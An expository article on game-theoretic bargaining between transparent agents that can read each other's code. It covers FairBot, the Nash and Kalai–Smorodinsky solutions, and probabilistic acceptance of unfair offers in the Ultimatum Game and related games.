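# Resisting unfair demands when transparent bargainers hold different notions of fairness

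## What goes wrong when bargainers can read each other's code but disagree about fairness?

In game theory, a bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by cooperating in more than one way but rank those ways differently. For example, a buyer and a seller who both want a sale still have to settle the price. The problem changes when the bargainers are transparent agents, meaning computer programs (or institutions with published rules) that can read each other's decision procedure before acting. If an agent's code shows that it will accept any deal better than nothing, it will receive offers barely better than nothing. The agent could instead accept only deals it considers fair, but then it will reach no deal with a counterpart that follows the same rule with a different idea of fairness.

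Two kinds of proposals try to avoid these failures. One changes how an agent responds to an unfair offer. The agent accepts less than its fair share only with reduced probability, or only when the other side also loses, so the other side never gains by demanding more. The other kind redefines the fair share so that an agent gains little or nothing from being able to hurt the other side.

### Payoffs, frontiers and programs

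A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants a given outcome, and the pair (9, 14) means 9 for the first player and 14 for the second. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome as a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own action, and as Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they reach no deal. Players may also agree to draw lots between two outcomes, which puts their expected payoffs on the straight line between the two. This is why frontiers in this field consist of straight edges or smooth curves rather than scattered points.

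The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between equilibrium and frontier. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

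Programs that read each other's code can escape this. A program's code can make its action depend on the opponent's code, so "I cooperate if you do" becomes a commitment that the other side can check. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such agents open-source game theory, and they include companies that read each other's bylaws. The crudest conditional program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed a better one called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system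 can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of it would cause both to cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds, which means the proof exists and both programs find it. They reach a binding agreement in a single encounter, without a court to enforce it or a second meeting. As long as the proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so an opponent cannot take advantage of it.

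It is unclear how well real programs can do this. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how long a proof search two such programs need before they cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which entrants received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models have since made the setting less hypothetical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. This task is much easier than predicting a program written to mislead,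 but the result is well beyond what the 2013 entrants managed.

### The slanted offer

FairBot decides whether to cooperate but not on what terms, because a single Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. With more rounds, there are several.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) has two transparent agents play the game above for four rounds. If both agents cooperate throughout, they get (12, 12), which lies on the Pareto frontier. If both defect throughout, they get (8, 8), which is a Nash equilibrium and here also the disagreement point. The first agent runs the second agent's code and finds that the second is willing to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the first cooperates in all four. The first agent would then get 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 and the second 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14. If the second agent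 foresees that the first will refuse, it will defect in every round.

The first agent gets 9 from the slanted deal and 8 from no deal, and (9, 14) is on the frontier too, so no other deal would be better for both agents. Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, because the second agent can read the first agent's code. If the code accepts anything above 8, the second agent can get 12 by proposing full cooperation or 14 by proposing the slanted deal, so it will propose the slanted deal. Every other self-interested agent that reads the code will do the same, and the first agent will never get (12, 12) from any of them. The slanted deal is also the worst whole-round deal the first agent would accept, because a second round of one-sided defection would leave it with 6, less than it gets from no deal. If the code instead refuses everything below 12, the second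 agent gets 12 by proposing full cooperation and only 8 by proposing the slanted deal.

An agent is exploitable, in this sense, if others gain by demanding more from it than its own idea of a fair outcome would give them. Whenever the agent has to carry out its refusal, it gets 8 instead of 9. The refusal makes up for this loss only because other agents, or the people who design them, adjust their proposals to the code they read. A program that demands (9, 14) from everyone would make the same demand anyway.

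A second problem affects agents who mean no harm. Suppose the second agent honestly believes that (12, 12) favours the first, and that the fair result is about (11, 13). (This figure, from Yudkowsky, is slightly generous, since a lottery that gives (9, 14) one time in three and (12, 12) otherwise averages 11 and 12.67.) The second agent will refuse (12, 12) as indignantly as the first refuses (9, 14). If each accepts nothing less than its own fair point, they defect for four rounds and get (8, 8). They disagreed over one unit of the first agent's payoff, but the first agent loses at least three units and the second at least four.

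An agent that settles for (11, 13) because the other side honestly believes that outcome is fair gives every future counterpart a reason to believe in something similar. Reading the code does not help much, because a designer can build a self-serving notion of fairness into an agent that will then apply it sincerely.

### Why sincere agents can disagree

In the four-round game, the equal payoffs that make (12, 12) look like the only fair outcome depend partly on the units chosen for each agent's utility. As Nash (1950) set out in *The Bargaining Problem*, a utility function represents a person's preferences among outcomes and lotteries, and if *u* represents them correctly, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Setting the utility of the disagreement point to zero fixes *b* but leaves *a* arbitrary. Multiplying the second agent's payoffs by ten turns full cooperation into (12,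 120) without changing what either agent would choose. "Split the gains equally" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how to convert one agent's units into the other's.

People have long disputed whether any conversion between agents' utility scales could be correct. The orthodox view in economics is that evidence about behaviour cannot settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that the evidence leaves the question open but argues that people can still make comparisons by treating certain states of affairs as morally significant, or by tying utility to something observable. This allows comparison among people who share the same convention, but two agents from different designers may have different conventions and would then disagree about which one to use.

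Yudkowsky does not try to resolve this. He assumes some "magical" rule that identifies the fair outcome and asks how an agent with such a rule should behave. A notion of fairness is a rule that picks a single outcome on the Pareto frontier, and an agent's fair point is the outcome its rule picks.

Disagreement about fairness causes less trouble in symmetric games. If swapping the players leaves the game unchanged, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, any impartial rule can recommend the same even outcome, whatever else it values. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* and conclude that the hard cases are asymmetric games, where impartial rules recommend different outcomes. Most real negotiations are asymmetric.

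### Two respectable rules, one frontier

The running example from here on has two players who get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. The frontier of their possible deals runs in straight lines from (0, 10) to (6, 8) to (10, 0). Between (0, 10) and (6, 8), player 2 gives up one unit for every three that player 1 gains. Between (6, 8) and (10, 0), player 2 gives up two units for every one that player 1 gains.

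The Nash bargaining solution, which is different from the Nash equilibrium, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. On the first edge the product is *x*(10 − *x*/3), which rises up to the corner at *x* = 6. On the second it is *x*(20 − 2*x*), which falls from there onwards, so the product is largest at the corner, (6, 8), where it is 48.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The solution should lie on the frontier. It should not depend on the units or the zero of anyone's utility. It should treat players in identical positions identically. And if it picks a deal from a large set, it should pick the same deal from any smaller set that still contains it, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, dividing player 1's payoffs by 6 and player 2's by 8 changes nobody's preferences and moves the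 corners to (0, 1.25), (1, 1) and (1.67, 0). No deal then has payoffs that add up to more than 2, so the whole set fits inside a larger, symmetric set containing every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. In that larger set the players' positions are identical, so they should get equal amounts, and as much as possible, which gives (1, 1). The smaller set also contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition it should be the solution there too. In the original units it is (6, 8).

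Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule starts from the most that each player could get from any deal the other would not reject outright, which is 10 for each in the example. It then gives both players the same fraction of their best case, as large as the frontier allows. Geometrically, the solution is the point where the line from (0, 0) to (10, 10) crosses the frontier. The crossing is on the second edge, where 20 − 2*x* = *x*, so *x* is 20/3 and the solution is about (6.67, 6.67). The players can reach it on average by a lottery that yields (6, 8) with probability 5/6 and (10, 0) with probability 1/6.

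Player 1 gets 6.67 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and 6 under Nash's, while player 2 gets 6.67 and 8, so they prefer different rules. Each also has a decent argument about whether deals that nobody ends up choosing should affect the outcome. Suppose every deal that gives player 1 more than 6 is removed. Nash's solution stays at (6, 8), but Kalai and Smorodinsky's moves to (5, 8.33) because the most player 1 could get has dropped from 10 to 6. Player 1 can reasonably object that having those better options did nothing to improve its payoff under Nash's rule. Player 2 can answer that player 1 shouldn't get more because of deals nobody would settle on.

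Nash's rule also has an awkward feature, which Kalai and Kalai (2011) describe as a lack of monotonicity. Suppose the frontier is poorer than in the standing example, with corners at (0, 10), (5, 8.33) and (10, 0). Nash's rule picks the middle corner, so player 2 gets 8.33. If the frontier then expands to that of the standing example, player 2 can have at least as much as before, and often more, whatever player 1 takes. Yet player 2's share falls to 8 under Nash's rule, while it rises from 6.25 to 6.67 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

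Stastny and colleagues' survey also includes the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of payoffs, and the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smaller of the two gains.

| Rule | What it does | Result in the example | After tripling player 1's units (shown in the old units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives equal fractions of each side's best case | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) |
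| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller gain | (6.67, 6.67) | (3, 9) |

The last column shows why the utilitarian and egalitarian rules need an agreed exchange rate between the players' utilities. Tripling player 1's numbers changes only the scale, yet player 1 then gets everything under the utilitarian rule and loses at least half of its share under the egalitarian rule. Requiring that rescaling not affect the outcome excludes both rules, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules meet that requirement and still disagree with each other. If player 1 holds out for 6.67, at most 6.67 is left for player 2, who is holding out for 8, so they fail to agree and both get 0.

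All of this takes the disagreement point as given. Nash's paper assumes that neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent. This excludes threats, which raise separate difficulties when used to gain bargaining power.

### From the blackboard to trained agents

Stastny and colleagues tested whether the same failure occurs in agents that learn their behaviour. In one small game, two players must choose the same option. Matching on the first option gives payoffs of (4, 1), matching on the second gives (2, 2), and a mismatch gives both players nothing. The utilitarian rule favours the first option, the egalitarian rule the second, and Nash's rule a fair coin toss between them. The researchers trained agents separately on a repeated version of this game and on a more elaborate one in which players collect coins on a grid, then paired them. In comparison games with a single cooperative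 outcome, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their results were a little worse when both had learned the same notion of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. These are toy environments, and the agents couldn't read each other's code, so the experiment tests the effect of disagreement about fairness, not of transparency. It does show that cooperation can break down without greed or bad faith, since every rule the researchers built in was impartial.

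As a remedy, the researchers gave some agents in the same experiments a set of acceptable rules instead of one, and let them switch when the partner seemed to be following another. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But when an agent willing to play by either of two rules met an agent that would play by only one, they ended up using the other agent's rule. Flexibility helped agents reach agreement but made them exploitable, like the agent that accepts (9, 14).

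A proposal for transparent bargainers therefore has to face three tests. The first is value lost, or how far below the frontier two agents land when both follow the proposal but hold different notions of fairness. In the standing example, the worst case is (0, 0). The second is exploitability, or whether anyone can gain by demanding more than the agent's fair point allows, or by adopting a notion of fairness because it gets them a better deal. The third is adoption, or whether agents whose designers never consulted each other would have reason to use the same rule.

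## How can an agent accept an unfair offer without rewarding it?

An agent can accept an unfair offer with some probability and refuse it otherwise, setting the probability low enough that the other side would expect to gain more by making a fair offer. This discourages unfair offers while still allowing some deals with a counterpart that honestly sees fairness differently.

### Deriving the probability

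Suppose one agent, the proposer, makes a single offer, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. The responder needs three numbers, all of them payoffs to the proposer. *F* is what the proposer would get at the responder's fair point, *D* is what it would get from the deal it demands, and *d* is what it gets if the responder refuses. The responder considers the demand unfair when *D* is greater than *F*. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects

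*pD* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The responder wants this to be less than *F*. Subtracting *d* from both sides gives *p*(*D* − *d*) < *F* − *d*, and therefore

*p* < (*F* − *d*)/(*D* − *d*).

Under the acceptance-probability rule, the responder accepts every offer that is fair or better. It accepts an unfair offer with a probability just under the proposer's fair gain over disagreement divided by the gain the proposer demands. A proposer that demands twice its fair gain therefore has its offer accepted slightly less than half the time.

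Rescaling the proposer's utility or moving its zero leaves the fraction unchanged. The responder may need an exchange rate between the two agents' utilities to decide what is fair, but it does not need one to calculate the probability once it has a fair point. The responder's own payoffs are not in the formula and matter only for choosing the fair point and checking that it prefers the deal to no deal.

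### Splitting ten dollars

Economists study this situation in its simplest form as the Ultimatum Game. The proposer suggests a division of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares it to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off, and there are no competing offers to settle the price.

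Suppose the responder thinks an even split is fair, so that *F* is 5 and *d* is 0. If the proposer offers $4 and demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the proposer offers $1 and demands $9, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9, or 56 per cent. In both cases the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it could have had for certain by offering an even split.

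| Offer to the responder | Acceptance-probability rule (just under, for unfair offers) | What the responder then expects | Acceptance equal to the share offered | Average human responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 50% | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 40% | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 30% | 45% |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 20% | 27% |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 10% | 20% |

The last column comes from an experiment that Yudkowsky quotes. People accept low offers much less often than the rule recommends, and a proposer facing the average subject loses by offering less than $5. The exception is a group that did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. By the rule's standard, this group was exploitable, because they accepted 92 per cent of $4 offers, which gave a proposer an expected $5.52, compared with $4.95 from offering them $5.

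People also accept $2 far more readily when they know that the experimenter did not let the proposer offer more. Under the rule, they should accept in that case, because the fair point has to be an outcome the players can reach, and refusing an offer that could not have been better deters nobody. For the same reason, Yudkowsky notes, a farmer should not reject a field for yielding an "unfair" amount of grain.

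When the random draw calls for rejecting an offer of $4, the responder has to turn down money it could take. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, an agent picks whichever action has the best effects from that point on, so the responder should take the $4. A proposer that foresees this will offer $1. Yudkowsky's alternative is logical decision theory, in which the responder treats its choice as the output of a procedure that the proposer may already have examined. The responder then weighs the $4 it loses now against the better offers that such a procedure attracts. The choice between the two theories matters to whoever writes a program and to any agent that can rewrite itself, but it doesn't affect what a program does if its code cannot change and the proposer has already read it.

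The formula puts no limit on what a responder may call fair. A responder that thinks $9 is its fair share sets *F* at 1 and accepts an even split slightly less than one time in five. The proposer can use the same arithmetic to protect itself, by offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. A responder that holds out for $9 then expects $4.50, less than the $5 it would get by accepting an even split.

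### Unequal positions and costly refusals

In the running example, suppose player 2 follows Nash's rule and considers (6, 8) fair, while player 1 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's and demands (6.67, 6.67). Player 2 thinks player 1 deserves 6, but player 1 is asking for 6.67 and would get 0 without a deal. Player 2 therefore accepts with a probability just under 6/6.67, or 90 per cent, and both players expect slightly less than 6, rather than the 0 they would get if player 2 always refused. If player 2 proposes instead, it asks for 8 when player 1 thinks 6.67 is fair, so player 1 accepts slightly less than 83 per cent of the time. Player 1 expects a little under 5 and player 2 a little under 6.67.

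The disagreement payoff matters a great deal when refusing is dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 5, both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average, which we can take as the fair point. A driver who insists on going straight is demanding 5 where 2 is fair, and gets −100 if the other refuses to swerve. The formula gives the other driver a probability of swerving of (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97 per cent.

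If a driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, the insistent driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2. A crash is so bad that a 3 per cent chance of one cancels the whole advantage of the demand. The driver who sometimes refuses to swerve shares that risk and averages −3.97, compared with −1 if it always swerved. That is still far better than the −100 it would get by never swerving against a driver who goes straight regardless.

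### Why the probability must stay below break-even

At the break-even probability, the proposer expects *F* whether it makes the fair offer or the unfair one. It might make either, and the responder does much worse if it gets the unfair offer. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* showed why relying on indifference is dangerous by describing "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. A tiny penalty for the unfair offer is enough to make a pirate choose the fair one, but an agent that places some small value on the other side's losses needs a larger penalty.

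Indifference also gives designers a reason to cheat. If every responder accepted at the break-even rate, an agent would lose nothing by having a self-serving notion of fairness, and it would gain if it ever met a responder that was slightly too generous.

The margin should also grow with the size of the demand. If the responder left every unfair proposer with exactly $4.99, a proposer that had already ruled out an even split would have no reason to offer $4 rather than $1. Yudkowsky therefore raises the break-even fraction to a power slightly above 1. For an offer of *q* dollars out of ten, the responder accepts with probability

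*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The proposer's expected payoff is then 5 × (5/*D*)^0.01, which falls slowly as the demand rises. It is about $4.99 for an offer of $4, $4.98 for an offer of $3 and $4.97 for an offer of $1. A larger exponent in the acceptance probability would make the proposer's payoff fall faster, but it would also reduce the responder's. With an exponent of 2, the responder would accept $4 only 69 per cent of the time, and would expect $2.78 from the offer instead of $3.33.

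How steeply a responder's acceptance probability should fall as offers get lower depends on who else is in the population. Suppose a responder accepts offers of $3 with probability 70 per cent, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some other agents are "doves" that accept the same offer 90 per cent of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. Yudkowsky calculates that a proposer that cannot tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5 once more than one agent in fourteen is a dove. With the exponent of 1.01, offering $3 to a responder that follows the rule earns the proposer less than two cents below what offering $5 does, so about one dove in eighty would be enough to make the low offer more profitable. This may help explain why people punish low offers much more harshly than the rule prescribes. The problem is smaller among transparent agents, because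 a proposer that reads each responder's code can make low offers to the doves alone.

### Refusing more often than necessary

A responder that rejects everything below $5 also gives the proposer a reason to offer $5. In the discussion of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on using the rule in everyday life, one reader asked what kind of proposer would treat the lottery differently from a plain refusal to accept less than half. A proposer that understands the policy and cares only about money would offer $5 in either case. The reader added that the lottery might even encourage over-optimistic proposers to make low offers.

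The objection is correct for proposers who respond to the incentive. But some proposers don't respond to it, because they honestly disagree about what is fair or have misjudged the situation, and the lottery helps in those cases. If one agent thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is, the lottery lets them complete the deal almost every time.

Under a simpler curve, the responder would accept with a probability equal to the share it receives, so it would accept 40 per cent of $4 offers and 10 per cent of $1 offers. If *x* is the share offered, the proposer expects 10*x*(1 − *x*) dollars, which is largest at an even split, so it has no incentive to offer less. But the responder then refuses half of all even splits, and two agents who agree completely about what is fair average $2.50 each. An exception for fair offers would fix this, but the responder would still average only $1.60 from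 an offer of $4, compared with $3.33 under the acceptance-probability rule, and the extra refusals would provide no additional deterrence.

An even harsher curve does not get the responder a better deal either. Another reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best reply is then to offer two-thirds of the money, but the responder accepts that offer only four times in nine. The responder's expected payoff is therefore $2.96, and the proposer's is $1.48. Both would do better if the proposer offered an even split and the responder accepted it.

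### What the rule requires

The proposer must not be able to predict the responder's random draw. Suppose the responder picks a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below the break-even fraction. A proposer that knows the number in advance can demand the most that the number allows. If the number is 0.8, it can take almost $6.25, and if the number is below 0.5, it can take nearly everything. On average, it gets about $8.47 of the $10. A proposer that can restart the responder with fresh random numbers until it agrees does even better, because the responder eventually accepts any demand.

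The acceptance-probability rule therefore requires that the proposer can learn from the responder's code how likely it is to accept an offer, but can't predict whether it will accept. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish between learning an agent's mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts, and learning the action it will actually take. Their example is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. Knowing that it plays each option a third of the time doesn't help an opponent, but someone who can predict its random numbers wins every round.

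The proposer also has to know that the responder follows the policy, since an unfair demand is attractive to anyone who expects the responder to give in. Transparent agents can show this with their code, but people need other evidence. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the head of a risk analytics team describes giving a manager a schedule of probabilities of staying before a performance review. The employee would certainly stay after the highest rating, and would stay with a probability of 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent if the company put the employee on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

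The manager did not see the roll. To make it checkable, the employee had offered to publish a hash of the random number generator's starting number before the roll and reveal the number afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, so the manager could not have predicted the result but could have confirmed that the employee had not changed the number. The manager thought this unnecessary. Nothing suggests that the employee worked out the percentages from the manager's payoffs, so the case is less a test of the rule than an example of someone announcing a lottery at work without causing offence. A reader warned that in a workplace less used to calculating risks, the same announcement could lose an employee the trust of colleagues.

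A further difficulty arises when an agent must pay to read the other side's policy. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, which will either split a profit of $40,000 with her or steal the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cooperates. Once she has paid, she will lend as long as her expected gain is positive, so Bob can lower the robot's cooperation rate to 100/120, or about 83 per cent. At that rate Alice gains nothing on average from lending and cannot recover her $2,000, so she has no reason to look, and without looking she will not lend. The researchers prove that, in any game where the examined agent sees the other's move before acting, paying to learn its mixed strategy cannot make both sides better off.

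The responder in the Ultimatum Game is in that position. The theorem is about gains to both sides, not about whether a known policy deters unfair demands. But the story of Alice and Bob shows how an agent can shift its policy in its own favor until nobody finds it worth reading. An agent that relies on the rule should make its policy as easy to inspect as it can.

The responder has to know *F*, *D* and *d*. Suppose it assumes that the proposer gets nothing without a deal, and so accepts an offer of $4 five times in six. If the proposer actually has another buyer worth $3 to it, the unfair demand earns it $5.50 on average, and the refusals no longer deter such demands. The offer must also be final, because a proposer that can make a better offer after a refusal loses less by starting low.

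### Where the rule came from

Schelling (1980) used the same arithmetic before the study of transparent programs began, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* about randomised promises and threats. In his example, a player called Row wants another player, Column, to choose option I instead of option II. Column gets 0 from option I. From option II it gets 1 if Row does nothing and −*X* if Row punishes it, which also hurts Row. If Row commits to punishing with probability *π*, Column expects (1 − *π*) − *πX* from option II. Column therefore does better with option I when *π* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). Setting *F* to 0, *D* to 1 and *d* to −*X* in the acceptance-probability rule gives the same minimum probability of refusal.

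Schelling also explains why Row should stay close to the minimum. If threats always worked, an excessive one would do no harm, because Row would never have to carry it out. But Row may have misjudged what Column wants, or Column may not have received the message or may be unable to comply. Row then loses in proportion to *π*, so the best threat barely exceeds the minimum. A deterrent can also fail because the two sides honestly disagree about fairness. But Schelling's calculation requires no notion of fairness from Row, which simply wants its way, so it would serve an extortionist equally well.

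Bargaining theorists arrived at the same fraction from the proposer's side. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) recounts how Harsanyi built on Zeuthen's 1930 work to justify Nash's solution by comparing the two players' risk limits. A player's risk limit is the highest probability of disagreement it would accept to pursue its own claim rather than settle for the other side's offer. With a disagreement payoff of zero, a player that claims *D* and could settle for *F* has a risk limit of 1 − *F*/*D*. A proposer that claims $6 and could settle for $5 will accept a risk of up to one in six, and the acceptance-probability rule makes the risk slightly higher than that.

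In *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, Moulin (1984) used such probabilities as bids in an auction. Each player bids a probability of disagreement, which applies if the other side rejects all compromise and demands its best possible outcome. The lower bidder proposes the compromise. A high bid makes the other side's ultimatum less attractive but risks losing the right to propose, and Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn show how these opposing incentives lead both players to the same bid and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. In the running example, that bid is one-third, so a player that demands its maximum of 10 gets it two times in three and expects 6.67, the same amount the compromise would give it.

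Moulin's auction is the closest precedent in the economic literature for the acceptance-probability rule, and the break-even probability is the same. But Moulin's players have both entered an auction with fixed rules, and their bids determine which compromise they reach. An agent using the acceptance-probability rule relies on its own fair point and can apply the rule even if its counterpart hasn't agreed to anything.

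Under Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that considers (12, 12) fair would refuse (11, 13) but could settle for (10, 11). One commenter on the 2013 post suggested a lottery instead, in which the agent accepts (11, 13) with 80 per cent probability and defects otherwise. This gives the two agents averages of 10.4 and 12. Another reader called this exploitable, because the agent does worse than its fair point while the other side does not. The commenter replied that the other side gains nothing by making the unfair offer, and that the agent could always give the other side slightly less.

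That exchange contains nearly the whole rule. By 2016, Yudkowsky had written it up, with the exponent of 1.01, as an informal suggestion first made in private discussion. The article acknowledges that nobody had derived a solution from first principles, and that something similar might well exist in the large literature on the Ultimatum Game.

The rule became better known through *planecrash*, a later work of fiction in which Yudkowsky has children learn it by dividing twelve sweets. A child offered five accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. In the story, the refusals are meant to leave neither side with a reason to distort its estimate of what is fair. They are not a punishment, since the offer may be an honest mistake. A 2024 extension applies the rule beyond dividing money to games in general, including the example of Chicken above. The agent works out a fair outcome and tries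 to coordinate on it. If the other side insists on more, the agent gives in just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by insisting.

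## What happens when both sides refuse to reward each other's demands?

The acceptance-probability rule assumes that one side makes an offer and the other responds. Transparent agents don't have to take turns, because each can read the other's code before either acts. If both refuse to reward demands they consider unfair, they can still reach a deal, but it will lie below the Pareto frontier. How far below depends on how much each agent penalises the other for disagreeing.

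### Two descending schedules

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is less fair to the agent than the previous one and also gives the other side less. In his example, (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), the agent's own payoff comes first and falls by two at each step, while the other side's falls by one. The agent can end the list well above the disagreement point if the deals become too lopsided, and it prefers no deal to anything past the end of the list.

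In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent considers (12, 12) fair, so with the same step sizes its list continues with (10, 11) and (8, 10). The second considers (11, 13) fair, and its list continues with (10, 11) and (9, 9). Both lists contain (10, 11), the compromise Yudkowsky proposes. The first agent still thinks this deal is unfair, but the second gets 11 from it instead of the 12 it could have had from (12, 12). The second agent can reason the same way, since the first gets 10 instead of the 11 it could have had from (11, 13).

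The schedule discourages self-serving notions of fairness, because an agent that exaggerates ends up worse off, but it doesn't protect the other side from them. Suppose the second agent had claimed that (10, 14) was fair. Its list would then continue with (9, 12) and (8, 10), and the two lists would meet at (8, 10). The second agent would lose one unit, while the first would lose two and end up no better off than with no deal.

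The discouragement works only if the other side really loses. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who thinks a buyer's price is unfairly low and offers half as many paperclips at that price. If the shop next door makes the same offer, the buyer can buy from both and get the full number at the low price. An agent therefore has to consider the other side's costs and alternatives when it writes its list. It also shouldn't adjust the list in a way that gives better terms to counterparts with more extreme claims.

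### Making the penalty smaller

A reader of Yudkowsky's post turned the list into a function. For each payoff the agent might receive, the function gives the most the agent will let the other side have. The function must be increasing, because otherwise the other side could gain by pushing the agent's payoff down.

Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two agents' payoffs, and let *k* be the amount each agent takes from the other for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of what it considers fair. In the four-round game, the first agent accepts a deal if

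*u*₂ ≤ 12 − *k*(12 − *u*₁),

and the second accepts it if

*u*₁ ≤ 11 − *k*(13 − *u*₂).

The best deal for both agents reaches both limits exactly. Solving the two equations shows that each agent then gets *k*/(1 − *k*) less than the other side considers fair for it. In Yudkowsky's schedule *k* is ½, so each agent gets one unit less than in (11, 12), and the deal is (10, 11). If *k* is ¾, each loses three units and the first agent gets only 8, the same as with no deal. If *k* is 1, the limits are parallel, so no deal reaches both.

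Each agent does better by reducing its own penalty. Suppose the first agent lowers its penalty *k* to zero while the second keeps its own at ½. The deal moves from (10, 11) to (10.5, 12), which is better for both. The second agent gets more because the first has stopped penalising it. That brings the second closer to the payoff it considers fair, so it penalises the first less. If both agents keep reducing their penalties, they approach (11, 12), where each gets what the other considers fair for it.

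Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the discussion, had directly proposed that outcome, the mutual-cap outcome, in which each side's notion of fairness caps the other side's payoff. In the running example, player 1 considers (6.67, 6.67) fair and player 2 considers (6, 8) fair. Player 2 therefore caps player 1 at 6 and player 1 caps player 2 at 6.67, which makes the mutual-cap outcome (6, 6.67). The players can reach it on average with a shared lottery that picks (6.67, 6.67) 60 per cent of the time, (6, 8) one-third of the time, and no deal the remaining one-fifteenth of the time.

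The mutual-cap outcome is better than what the acceptance-probability rule achieves, which is just under (6, 6) when player 1 makes the demand and just under (5, 6.67) when player 2 does. It gives each player the better of its two results. Under the acceptance-probability rule, player 2 refuses some demands to limit player 1's payoff, but each refusal also leaves player 2 with nothing. In the shared lottery, the players hold player 1 to 6 mostly by replacing player 1's preferred deal with player 2's, so they need fewer failures.

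The mutual-cap outcome also requires no exchange rate between the players' utilities once each has a fair point. If all of player 1's payoffs are tripled, player 2's cap on player 1 triples too, and the players end up with the same deal. A positive penalty does require an exchange rate, because *k* compares one player's losses with the other's and is meaningless until the players settle on units.

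The caps matter only when each side's notion of fairness favours itself. If player 1 considered (6, 8) fair and player 2 considered (6.67, 6.67) fair, the caps would be 6.67 and 8, and no deal gives both players that much. Each would gladly accept the other's proposal, and they would only have to choose between the two.

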